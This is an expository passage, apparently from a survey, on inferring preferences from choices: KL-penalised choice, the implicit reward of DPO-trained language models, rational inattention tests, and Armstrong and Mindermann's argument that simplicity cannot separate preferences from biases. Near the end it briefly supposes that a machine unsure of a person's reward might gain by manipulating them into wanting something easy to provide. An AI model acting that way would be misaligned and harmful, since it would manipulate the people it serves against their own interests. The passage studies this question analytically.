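Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*, so π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) exp(βU(a)).

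Ordinary softmax choice is the special case in which the default gives every option the same probability. At β = 0 the agent follows its default, and as β grows it gets closer to always taking the best option that the default allows. If the default gives an option zero probability, the agent never takes it, however good it is. Economic models of rational inattention lead to a similar formula.

### Habit or preference

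An observer who knows β and the default can run the formula in reverse. For two options A and B,

U(B) − U(A) = (1/β) [log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − log(π(A)/π₀(A))].

Suppose an agent with β = 1 picks A and B equally often. If its default is to take A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, then B is worth about 1.39 units more than A, because log(0.5/0.2) − log(0.5/0.8) ≈ 1.39. If its default is to take each half the time, the two are worth the same. If its default is to take B 80 per cent of the time, A is worth about 1.39 units more than B.

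*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes a procedure that could lead an agent to choose A and B equally often despite a strong habit of choosing A. The agent draws an option at random from its default and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − U\*)), where U\* is the utility of the best option. Otherwise it draws again. With the 80–20 default favoring A and B worth 1.39 more, the agent accepts B every time it draws it but accepts A only a quarter of the time. Each draw therefore has a 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 chance of ending in A and a 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 chance of ending in B, so the agent needs 2.5 draws on average. An agent with an even default and no preference would also choose A and B equally often, but it would always accept the first option it drew. Someone who saw only the final choices could not tell the two agents apart.

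Any choice probabilities π fit any utility function U if the agent's default is proportional to π(a) exp(−βU(a)). An observer therefore needs to know the default to tell habit from preference, and one who knows nothing about it can't use the choice probabilities to rule out any utility function.

Paying the agent to take B does not show whether the original balance between A and B came from habit or preference. With β = 1, a bonus worth one unit raises B's share from 50 to 73 per cent under any of the three defaults, so the size of the change reveals only β. Changing β would help. If the observer hurries the agent so that β falls to 0.5, an agent that prefers B but usually takes A by default will take B only a third of the time, while an agent with an even default and no preference will still take it half the time. The observer can use bonuses to measure β with and without time pressure,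 but must assume that hurrying the agent changes neither its default nor its utilities.

An observer who knows the default must also know the sign of β to tell which option the agent prefers. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* derives a formula for pairs of utilities and inverse temperatures that lead to the same choices. It includes negative values of β, which describe an agent that seeks out what it likes least. With the 80–20 default and β = −1, an agent that picks A and B equally often values A at 1.39 more than B. This agent is a milder version of the one with the faulty operating system that Rubinstein and Salant described.

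Ortega and Braun's original conversion has no separate default, and it assigns A and B the same utility because the agent picks them equally often. The two accounts are compatible because Ortega and Braun treat the default as having utilities of its own, to which the agent adds the new ones. The 80–20 default contributes 1.39 units in favour of A and the new utilities contribute 1.39 in favour of B, so they cancel.

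### The implicit reward of a language model

When developers fine-tune a language model, they often know the default exactly, because it is the model they started with. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show people pairs of responses to a prompt and record which one each person prefers. They then fit a reward function r(x, y), which scores a response y to a prompt x. The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose between two responses by the softmax rule with β = 1. Finally, they train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model, π_ref. The standard objective is the expected reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from π_ref, so it is the same as Ortega and Braun's, with the starting model as the default. For each prompt, the optimal model satisfies

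π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x),

and rearranging this gives the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/β) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + (1/β) log Z(x).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) turned this identity into a training method. (The paper's β corresponds to 1/β here.) Computing Z(x) requires a sum over every possible response, which takes far too much computation. But Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Developers can therefore put the log-probability ratios directly into the Bradley–Terry model and adjust the language model until it predicts people's choices well, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the link between reward and optimal policy as the method's key idea.

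The ratio can rank responses very differently from the model's probabilities. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 0.01 to 0.04 and lowers that of another from 0.50 to 0.25. With β = 1, the first response's training reward is log 8, or about 2.1 units, higher than the second's, although the trained model still gives the second response about six times as often. Utilities read directly from a model's logits, the scores behind its probabilities, would reflect the starting model's probabilities as well as the effect of the reward.

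The ratio leaves one constant per prompt undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions lead to the same human choices and the same optimal model. An observer can learn that training rewarded one soup recipe more than another, but not whether it rewarded either recipe more than an answer to a tax question. The ambiguity resembles potential shaping, which also leaves one free number for each state.

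The reward is what the training objective favoured, which need not be what the model wants. It represents the preferences of the people who compared the responses only as well as the Bradley–Terry model and their data allow.

The identity also requires that training reached the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues tested this kind of training on a task where they knew the true reward, a classifier's estimate of how positive a film review was. They compared their method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the same objective. Their method earned more reward for the same KL divergence, even when PPO used the true reward, so the PPO models had stopped short of the optimum. The log-probability ratio of such a model still defines a reward function for which the model would be optimal, but this is not the reward function its developers used.

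In other cases, the starting model is unavailable. For a public set of dialogues whose responses came from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned another model on the preferred responses as a substitute. The substitute is good enough for training a new model, but an observer who uses the wrong starting model to work out a reward will mistake part of the difference between the two starting models for reward. If developers train a model in several stages, each of which reaches its optimum, and the observer compares the final version with the original, the ratio gives a weighted sum of all the stages' rewards. The observer can't separate those rewards without the versions in between.

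Developers may also leave out the KL penalty. The optimal model then gives all its probability to the responses with the highest reward, as an agent does when β grows without limit. Its probabilities would then show which response scored best, but not by how much. If training stops earlier, the probabilities depend on the learning algorithm and how long it ran, and the formula no longer converts them into rewards.

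## Choices made with costly attention

A shopper may take a bruised apple because she did not see the bruise, but an observer who knows only that she chose it over an undamaged orange can't rule out that she likes bruised fruit. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) starts from this problem that ordinary choice data mix up what people want with what they perceive. Softmax models treat such mistakes as noise, while economists who study attention try to explain them by assuming that looking takes effort and that the shopper looks only as carefully as is worth the effort.

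### Buying information before choosing

Christopher Sims developed this idea, known as rational inattention, in a series of papers from 1998 onwards. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, apply it to an agent that must pick one of several actions. The payoff vᵢ of each action i depends on the state of the world, which the agent doesn't know. The agent proceeds as follows:

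1. It starts with a prior belief about the state.
2. It picks a signal to observe. The signal can be about anything and as noisy as the agent likes, but it costs λ times the mutual information between signal and state.
3. It observes the signal, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

If the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each have the same fixed cost, the cost of attention can be interpreted as the average total cost of its questions. By Shannon's coding theorem, the average number of questions it needs is roughly proportional to the mutual information.

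An agent that pays for information will not pay to distinguish two signals that lead it to the same action. Each action it takes therefore goes with a single belief, and the cost equals λ times the mutual information between state and action. This removes the signals from the problem. What remains is to choose, for each state, the probability of taking each action, and Matějka and McKay show that the best probabilities satisfy

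Pᵢ(v) = Pᵢ⁰ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ⁰ exp(vⱼ/λ),

where Pᵢ⁰ is the average probability of action i over all states. This is the formula for KL-penalised choice, with 1/λ in place of β and Pᵢ⁰ in place of the default. But here the default is not a habit that the agent brings along. The agent's beliefs and the cost of information determine it, because the agent chooses the averages that maximise the expected value of λ log Σⱼ Pⱼ⁰ exp(vⱼ/λ). If nothing distinguishes the actions beforehand, the averages are equal and the formula reduces to ordinary softmax.

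### A stall with one fresh crate

Suppose each morning either the apples or the oranges are fresh, with equal probability, and the shopper can't tell which at a glance. A fresh fruit of either kind is worth 1 to her and a stale one is worth 0. If λ = 1 and information is measured using natural logarithms, she takes the fresh fruit with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73 per cent.

We can check this directly. If she is right with probability q, her expected payoff is q, and her information costs log 2 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. As q rises, the payoff grows at a rate of 1 and the cost at a rate of log(q/(1 − q)), so she stops when q/(1 − q) = e. She has then bought 0.16 bits of information for 0.11, and her net payoff is 0.62 instead of the 0.50 she would get by guessing. (If a bit cost 1, information would be dearer and she would be right 67 per cent of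 the time.)

If both numbers double, so that a fresh fruit is worth 2 and λ = 2, she is again right 73 per cent of the time, because only the ratio of payoff to cost enters the formula. Someone who cares little about freshness but judges it easily makes the same choices as someone who cares a lot but finds it hard to judge. If the observer pays her a bonus of one coin for picking the fresh fruit, and her accuracy rises from 73 to 88 per cent, he can work out that freshness and λ are each worth one coin. But this doesn't show how much a coin matters to her.

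Her beliefs also affect what she takes. Suppose apples are fresh on 60 per cent of mornings and she knows it. She takes an apple 87 per cent of the time when apples are fresh, but an orange only 52 per cent of the time when oranges are fresh. Overall, she takes an apple 72 per cent of the time. A seller who counted the fruit she took would think she preferred apples, although she cares only about freshness. Once apples are fresh on more than 73 per cent of mornings, she stops looking and always takes an apple, even when it is stale.

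She would do the same if she merely believed that apples were usually fresh. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that infers what someone wants while allowing for such false beliefs and for inconsistency over time. Human subjects who saw the same choices also explained them by systematic deviations from optimal behaviour.

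Costly attention can make an agent's preferences appear to reverse. Suppose an investor can keep her money or buy a share that gains 0.5 if a company wins a court case and loses 3 if it doesn't. She thinks the two outcomes equally likely, and λ = 1. Investigating the case isn't worth the attention it takes, so she always keeps her money. Then a second share becomes available, which gains 10 if the company loses and loses 10 if it wins. Now investigating is worthwhile, and when she finds that the company will probably win, she buys the first share. She goes from never buying that share to buying it almost half the time, although the share itself hasn't changed. Matějka and McKay point out that this can't happen in a random utility model, the standard model in which each chooser takes the option with the highest utility and utilities vary randomly.

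### Caplin and Dean's test

An observer needs richer data than a list of choices to allow for inattention without using it to explain away every choice. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean showed in 2015 that the probability of each action in each state is enough, if the observer also knows the agent's prior and the payoff of every action in every state. An experimenter can obtain all this in a laboratory, for example by showing subjects a screen of red and blue dots, paying them for correctly saying which colour is more common, and repeating the task many times with different prizes.

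The first condition, no improving action switches (NIAS), requires that the agent make the best use of whatever it has learned. Across the occasions when it takes a given action, no other action would have given it a higher average payoff. Suppose apples are fresh on 75 per cent of mornings and oranges on the rest. The shopper takes an apple 80 per cent of the time when apples are fresh and 50 per cent of the time when oranges are, so she has clearly learned something. Yet she takes a stale orange on 15 per cent of all mornings and a fresh one on only 12.5 per cent. She would do better to take an apple every time she now takes an orange, so her choices violate NIAS however little she knew.

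This assumes that a fresh orange is worth no more to her than a fresh apple. If the observer doesn't know what they are worth, he can use her choices to put bounds on their relative value. Her choices of oranges make sense only if a fresh orange is worth at least 0.15/0.125 = 1.2 times as much to her as a fresh apple, and her choices of apples make sense only if it is worth at most 4.8 times as much. The observer can thus infer from her mistakes that she prefers oranges, even though she takes apples on most mornings, and he needs no theory of the cost of attention to do so.

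The other condition, no improving attention cycles (NIAC), compares decisions with different stakes. It requires that the agent could not raise its total payoff by reassigning the information it acquired among those decisions in a cycle. Suppose the shopper is right 80 per cent of the time when a fresh fruit is worth 1, and 70 per cent when it is worth 2. Her total payoff is 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2. If she had swapped her levels of attention, it would have been 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3. The swap would not change the total cost of information if the cost of each level of attention were the same at both stakes, so no such cost can explain her behaviour.

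If the data satisfy both conditions, some cost function explains them, and the observer can put bounds on it. Suppose she is right 73 per cent of the time when the stakes are 1 and 88 per cent when they are 2. She did not think the extra 15 points of accuracy worth buying at the lower stakes, so they must cost at least 0.15. She did at the higher stakes, so they cost at most 0.30. (Under Shannon's measure with λ = 1 they cost about 0.22.)

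Dean later ran experiments with Neligh. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) reports that their participants' choices were broadly consistent with optimal learning when the test assumed no particular form of cost. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) uses an experiment with two states as an illustration. There, NIAS requires only that subjects take each action more often in the state where it pays, and the pooled data clearly satisfy this.

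### The same test in classical form

NIAC resembles the axioms for purchases, since both forbid cycles, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that the resemblance is exact. The observer knows the payoffs and looks for a cost function, just as in the classical problem he knows the budgets and looks for a utility function. The information the agent acquires takes the place of the bundle of goods. One source counts as more information than another if the second is a garbled version of the first, because garbling can never make information more useful.

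Let αₖ be the information that the agent acquired in problem k, and J(α, Uₖ) the most it could expect to earn there with information α. The data fit costly learning if there are positive numbers cₖ and wₖ such that, for all j and k,

cⱼ ≥ cₖ + wₖ [J(αⱼ, Uₖ) − J(αₖ, Uₖ)].

These inequalities have the same form as Afriat's, but here each cₖ is the cost of the information and wₖ is the weight of payoffs relative to that cost in problem k. NIAC is the special case in which all the weights are equal. GARP corresponds to letting the weights vary, so it is easier to satisfy. The shopper who was right 80 per cent of the time at low stakes and 70 per cent at high stakes fails NIAC, but she satisfies GARP if attention cost her at least twice as much on the second occasion, perhaps because she was tired.

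Given a solution, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy construct a cost function that fits:

C(α) = maxₖ {cₖ + wₖ [J(α, Uₖ) − J(αₖ, Uₖ)]}.

This cost function is convex and never decreases as information improves. An observer can therefore assume both properties without loss of generality, just as he can assume a concave utility function when he looks at a finite list of purchases.

### When the payoffs or the states are missing

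Caplin and Dean's test depends heavily on the observer knowing the payoffs. In *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2023) instead consider an observer who knows exactly what information costs the agent but not what the agent wants. They prove that this observer can learn almost nothing about the agent's preferences from its behaviour in a single menu, because any behaviour whose information has a finite cost can be approximated arbitrarily closely by behaviour that is optimal for some utility function.

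For Shannon's measure, the formula of Matějka and McKay shows why. Take any probabilities Pₐ(ω) of choosing action a in state ω, all above zero, and let Pₐ⁰ be their average over states. Inverting the formula, as for KL-penalised choice, gives utilities that fit them:

u(a, ω) = λ log(Pₐ(ω)/Pₐ⁰).

On this reading, a shopper who takes the stale fruit 73 per cent of the time is attentive and values stale fruit at 1 more than fresh. Lipnowski and Ravid show that accepting a utility function only if the observed behaviour is its unique optimum does little to exclude such readings when better information always costs more and the agent is flexible enough in what it can learn.

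Choices from several menus reveal more than choices from one. With Shannon's measure, if the agent sometimes chooses a and sometimes b, the ratio of Pₐ(ω)/Pₐ⁰ to P_b(ω)/P_b⁰ depends only on λ and the utilities of a and b in state ω, so it must be the same in every menu where the agent sometimes chooses each. Lipnowski and Ravid derive equations of this kind for a wide class of smooth cost functions. They also show that an observer who knows the cost function can often infer the agent's utilities from its choices in the largest menu and then predict its choices in every smaller one.

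Outside the laboratory, observers often can't see the state. A researcher who studies bail decisions knows how many defendants a judge releases, but usually not how those decisions relate to who would have reoffended. In *Revealed Information*, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025) work out which pairs of prior and utility function could have produced the observed frequencies, without assuming what the judge knew about each case.

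Suppose a judge detains 30 per cent of defendants and believes that 10 per cent of all defendants would reoffend. Even if he identifies all of them, they make up only a third of those he detains, so the people he detains have, on average, at most a one-in-three chance of reoffending. This makes sense only if he thinks releasing someone who reoffends is at least twice as bad as detaining someone who wouldn't. If he learns less about the defendants, he must be even more averse to releasing someone who reoffends. A researcher can therefore put a lower bound on the strength of his preference without observing any outcomes.

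The bound depends on the prior of 10 per cent. A judge who believes that 40 per cent would reoffend could detain 30 per cent while regarding the two errors as equally bad. Doval and colleagues note that the question becomes trivial if both the prior and the utility function are free, because some choice of the two always makes the judge indifferent between his options, and any choice frequencies are consistent with indifference.

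### Preferences over information

An agent's interest in information is evidence about what it wants. Suppose someone takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30 per cent or more. She gains nothing from a more precise forecast that changes 10 per cent to either 0 or 20, because she leaves the umbrella at home in any case. But she would like one that changes 30 per cent to either 20 or 40, since it could affect her decision. An observer who sees which forecasts she prefers can infer the chance of rain at which she starts taking an umbrella.

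In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, Whitmeyer (2024) considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has finitely many useful actions. He proves that a finite list of comparisons between sources of information is enough to identify those actions, apart from their names and any duplicates, and the beliefs at which each is best. The observer need not know the agent's prior. But the right list depends on the decision problem, so an observer who doesn't already know the beliefs at which the best action changes may have to search for them.

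Comparisons alone don't show how much is at stake. A threshold of 30 per cent shows that getting wet is a little over three times as bad as carrying an umbrella, but both might matter very little. Whitmeyer shows that the observer can work out how much is at stake from finitely many facts about how much more useful one source is than another. Only payoffs that don't depend on what the agent does, such as a dislike of rainy days in general, then remain hidden.

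Observers sometimes want to know what people would choose if they were better informed. For example, a firm launching a product may want to forecast what customers will pay once they have used it. The standard way to elicit this amount is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. A participant names the most she would pay, the experimenter draws a price at random, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than the amount she named. This gives her no reason to misstate her value, but little reason to find out what it is.

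*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) adds a bet in which participants, before stating their own valuations, predict the average of everyone's valuations and receive a large bonus if they are accurate. Any mistake that many participants share, such as believing the same misleading advertisement, would shift the average, so each participant has a reason to learn about it. They keep learning until their remaining errors are uncorrelated. In a large sample these errors cancel out, so the average approaches the population's true average value.

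This holds in the game's favourable equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone. In the unfavourable equilibria, the estimate is still no worse than one made by someone who knew the participants' prior beliefs but couldn't run an experiment. The standard mechanism can do worse than that even in its favourable equilibria. Camara and colleagues assume that the experimenter can recruit and pay without limit and that everyone can learn their own value at a finite cost.

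They also prove that no mechanism can give the same guarantees for estimates that differ meaningfully from an average, such as how many people would buy at a given price. A simple case suggests why. Suppose half the population would value the product at 10 and half at nothing, and nobody knows which half they are in. If everyone names 5, the firm gets the average right but concludes that nobody will pay 8, when half would.

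### Options the agent never considered

A rationally inattentive agent knows what its options are and is uncertain only about their payoffs, but real shoppers may overlook an option altogether. If the pears are behind a pillar, a shopper's choice of an apple doesn't show that she prefers apples to pears. In models of limited consideration, the agent notices some of the options and then chooses the best of those. An observer who sees only the final choice must work out both what the agent noticed and what it prefers.

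Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) ran a large online experiment that varied both the available options and how hard it was to consider them. The standard random utility model could not explain how the population chose. A model in which people differ in their tastes and notice options at random, with logit probabilities, did better. Varying the difficulty makes the evidence useful for studying preferences because, if tastes stay the same while considering options gets harder, a change in choices must come from attention.

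*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) combines the two approaches by assuming that it takes attention to identify the options as well as to learn the state. An agent in Matějka and McKay's model never takes an action that is worse than another in every state, but an agent in Engh's sometimes does so by accident. Choices shift towards whatever is common when options are hard to tell apart, and towards the agent's usual behaviour when states are hard to learn. If most of the apples in a crate are bruised, for example, a shopper who dislikes bruises will sometimes pick a bruised one. According to Engh, a designer can make people better off by giving more exposure to the things they already tend to choose, without estimating their utilities.

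### Whether Shannon's measure is the right cost

Most applied work assumes that the cost of attention is proportional to mutual information. Matějka and McKay note that, within a single choice problem, a more general function of mutual information leads to the same formula, with λ replaced by the cost of one more unit of information at the optimum. The assumption of proportionality matters when an observer predicts behaviour in one problem from behaviour in another.

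Shannon's measure precisely predicts how accuracy responds to incentives. In the two-crate example, the log of the odds of being right equals the payoff divided by λ. A shopper who is right 73 per cent of the time when the stakes are 1 must be right 88 per cent of the time when they are 2, and 95 per cent when they are 3. If she instead had a fixed capacity for information, as Sims assumed in 2003, her accuracy in this example would not depend on the stakes.

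The measure also doesn't depend on what the states are, and Luce would have objected to that. By this measure, telling 51 red dots from 49 takes as much attention as telling 90 from 10, provided the two possibilities are equally likely in each task and the agent must be equally accurate in both. This is doubtful, since close numbers of dots are harder to tell apart. A second noisy look at the same thing also adds less information than the first, so the measure counts it as taking less attention, though it may take just as much effort.

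In Dean and Neligh's experiments, subjects attended more closely when more was at stake, which is consistent with rational inattention but not with a fixed capacity for attention. However, the pattern did not fit a model with attention costs proportional to Shannon entropy. A more flexible model fitted better because it allowed accuracy to respond to incentives differently than Shannon's measure implies, and allowed some states to be harder to tell apart than others.

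Lipnowski and Ravid describe one of the many alternatives theorists have proposed, a cost by Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz. It has a separate parameter for each pair of states, so it can make 51 and 49 dots harder to distinguish than 90 and 10. It is a posterior-separable cost, meaning that it assigns a number to each belief the agent might end up with and takes the average. Theories of how people deliberate give these costs some support. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) cites results by Hébert and Woodford and by Morris and Strack showing that agents who gather evidence gradually until they decide make the same choices as if they had acquired all their information at once under a posterior-separable cost.

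Allowing more general information costs makes it harder to tell inattention from taste. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that if the cost need not take Shannon's form, rational inattention can reproduce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model, in which utility is a fixed part plus a random one. The result holds for a given prior, meaning the agent's beliefs before acquiring information. An observer who sees choices under only one prior therefore can't tell from such probabilities whether the agent has steady tastes and poor information or full information and changeable tastes. Changing the prior could distinguish the two, since only the inattentive agent has a reason to respond.

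An observer who assumes the wrong attention cost will also misjudge the strength of preferences. Suppose the shopper's accuracy rises only from 73 to 80 per cent when a fresh fruit becomes twice as valuable to her. If the seller assumes Shannon's measure with λ = 1, he will infer that its value rose from 1 to 1.39. Caplin and Dean's conditions avoid this error because they don't depend on a particular attention cost, but to check one of them, NIAC, the seller would already need to know that the value had doubled.

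## Separating preferences from irrationality by simplicity

An observer who knows how an agent turns preferences into choices can often infer much of what it wants, though several reward functions may still fit its behaviour. But nobody has a complete account of human biases, so anyone who studies people has to infer their biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two, and argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't separate them either.

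Suppose the fruit stall also sells cake, and a shopper buys cake when she is hungry and an apple when she isn't. She may enjoy cake more when she is hungry, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation on an empty stomach. A friend who wants to help her should bring cake in the first case and hide it in the second.

### Any reward fits any policy

To make the observer's task as easy as they can, Armstrong and Mindermann assume he knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π, so he can already predict everything the agent will do. He only has to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which maps reward functions to policies. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and errors. Softmax choice with a fixed β is one planner, and always picking the worst option is another. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if p(R) = π.

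Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also states that any planner capable of producing π does so for some reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and rules out only the planners that could never have produced it.

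The shopper has two options in each of two states, so she could have four policies. If the observer considers every possible planner equally likely, then each policy has a probability of 1/4 whatever her reward function is. He therefore learns nothing about her reward from her policy, like the observer in Harwood and colleagues' setting who knows neither the reward nor the environment. To do better, he needs different beliefs about planners. As Armstrong and Mindermann put it, the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is

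P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners, and this has no value until the observer supplies P(p).

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can ignore the reward in all of them. Amin and Singh's observer could remove most of the ambiguity by designing environments, but only because he knew the agent was optimal.

Anyone who acts on a guess can lose a lot of reward because of this ambiguity. Suppose a machine must give the shopper either cake or an apple, with no information except that each has a reward between −1 and 1. A wrong choice loses at most 2. If the machine tosses a coin, its expected loss in the worst case is 1, and no other policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which it loses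 at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

### Why the shortest explanation might be right

A planner that returns the same policy for every reward function seems contrived, and scientists usually exclude such explanations with Occam's razor, which favors the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann make this principle precise using Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop prints them, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

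An observer can turn this into a prior by giving each explanation a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its length in bits, so each additional bit halves the probability. Suppose a shopper takes the cheaper of two fruits on 1,000 occasions. An explanation that lists her choices needs 1,000 bits, while "she takes the cheaper fruit" might need 50. The rule then starts out 2⁹⁵⁰ times as probable as the list, and it also predicts her next choice.

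Theorists disagree about how far such successes justify the principle. Daniel Herrmann has argued that learning theory supports methods that favour complex hypotheses equally well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he leaves out conditions that exclude those methods, but they defend the simplicity-based algorithms as a practical tool rather than as a proof that simple hypotheses are true. In either case, simplicity is useful because it helps select explanations that predict well. But the shopper's observer already predicts perfectly, and he wants to use simplicity to choose between explanations that all make the same predictions.

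### Three short explanations of the shopper

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that fit any policy and that few people would accept. In the shopper's case they are:

| Her state and option | Reward if she wants nothing | Reward if she is greedy | Reward if she is anti-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, takes cake (her choice) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Hungry, takes an apple | 0 | 0 | 0 |
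| Not hungry, takes cake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not hungry, takes an apple (her choice) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If she wants nothing, her planner ignores the reward and returns the policy. If she is greedy, she takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and her reward function rewards exactly what she does. If she is anti-greedy, she takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and her reward function penalises exactly what she does.

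None of these can be much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. Whoever has a planner and a reward function that fit can apply one to the other and obtain the policy, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

Conversely, a programmer who has the shortest program for the policy can turn it into any of the three with a few more lines. For the agent that wants nothing, the planner returns π for every input, and the reward function is the constant 0. For the greedy agent, the reward function runs π and returns 1 if the result matches the action taken, and the planner loops over the actions to find the one with the highest reward. The anti-greedy agent uses the same code with two signs changed.

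Changing both signs works for the explanation that people would find natural, too. Suppose the shopper really does value apples above cake and takes what she values most, except that hunger makes her grab the sweeter option. Now suppose instead that she values cake above apples and takes what she values least, except that hunger makes her grab the sweeter option. She behaves identically in both cases. In general, define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

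−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

so every explanation has an opposite that fits equally well. Rubinstein and Salant's agent with the faulty operating system is a case of this, as is a softmax agent with a negative β.

### What is proved and what is argued

The constants in these comparisons depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the natural explanation and every rival needs a billion bits. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if building any of the three explanations from one that fits, or changing both signs, never adds more than c bits to the shortest description. They prove that in such a language, each of the three explanations is at most c bits longer than the shortest one that fits, and any explanation and its opposite differ in length by at most c bits.

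They do not prove that c is small, or that one ought to use a language in which it is. Ten bits already correspond to odds of 1,024 to 1, so a modest constant could decide which explanation is favoured, and it need not favour the true one. Ordinary programming languages express "take the highest" and "take the lowest" equally briefly, so they don't help determine the sign. In most scientific problems, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because wrong explanations make wrong predictions. Here all the explanations predict the same behaviour, so more data cannot remove whatever advantage the language gives one of them.

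The claim that the natural explanation is longer than the other three is a conjecture. A standard rule for description length shows what it amounts to. Since the planner and the reward function determine the policy,

K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R | π),

where the last term is the number of bits needed to pick out the pair for someone who already has the shortest program for the policy. For the greedy explanation it is a handful. Armstrong and Mindermann think that it is large for any "reasonable" explanation, by which they mean one that agrees with human judgements about rationality.

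They first point out how much a reasonable explanation has to specify. In a 2004 experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation must state how large each such distortion is in every situation. The greedy explanation has none to specify, because on that account people want exactly what they choose.

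People also disagree about what is rational. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that subjects disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable explanation contains information about whoever is judging, and that this information isn't in the policy. They add that philosophers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

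Critics answer that a complicated explanation can still be the shortest. If a brain produces behaviour by pursuing certain goals with certain biases, the shortest program for its policy may contain those goals and biases. The natural explanation would then be barely longer than that program, and the other three would be slightly longer still, since each would consist of the program and a wrapper. Critics also worry that the argument would undermine physics, where one could replace every law with "whatever happens, happens".

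The first objection is a good one. Measuring anchoring in every situation takes many bits, but the policy already contains most of them, because it records what people pay. The bits that matter are the ones needed to decide which effects are errors. Disagreement about rationality suggests that no obvious rule decides this, though there could be a short rule that no one has found. Even if the critics are right that the natural explanation is the shortest, it is only a few bits shorter than its opposite.

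Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting computing time as well as length doesn't exclude the greedy explanation if planners can read the code of a reward function. The greedy planner runs the policy once for every available action, but a planner that reads the code can recognise the wrapper and run the policy just once. The agent that wants nothing needs no additional time in any case. Limiting only the length of the reward function still allows that agent, and limiting only the length of the planner still allows the greedy one. Requiring the two to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one explanation can be used in some states and the other in the rest.

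### Assumptions from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no observation of behaviour could establish. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is acting irrationally even though the theorem applies to human observers too.

Interpreting the shopper's choices takes more than one such assumption. If the observer assumes that she is nearly optimal, he can exclude the anti-greedy explanation. But she is perfectly optimal if she is greedy, and also if she wants nothing, since every choice is then equally good. He might also assume that she cares what she eats, and that hunger doesn't change which of the two foods she values more. If she is hungry a tenth of the time, he can now conclude that she values apples more, since that makes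 her wrong a tenth of the time instead of nine-tenths. If hunger does change her tastes, his conclusion is false, and nothing she does will reveal the error.

Economists routinely make assumptions of this kind. In their models of choice over time, people maximise their expected reward. If someone acts differently in what looks like the same state, economists assume she has information they lack, which makes her choices look random to them. This can work well in a suitable domain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), which compares these models with inverse reinforcement learning, describes a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Travellers plausibly choose routes that suit them most of the time, but the same assumption would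 imply that the shopper wants cake whenever she buys it.

Normative assumptions also matter when someone tries to influence the agent. Suppose a man buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. The advertisement may have made him want the product, or it may have made him act against wants that haven't changed, and his behaviour fits both accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's reward function as putting them in a situation where their own policy scores poorly on that function. An observer can apply this definition only after choosing a planner and a reward function. A machine that is unsure which reward function is correct may expect to gain by overriding the person's reward function if it can make them want something that is very easy to provide.

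### Learning biases and goals together

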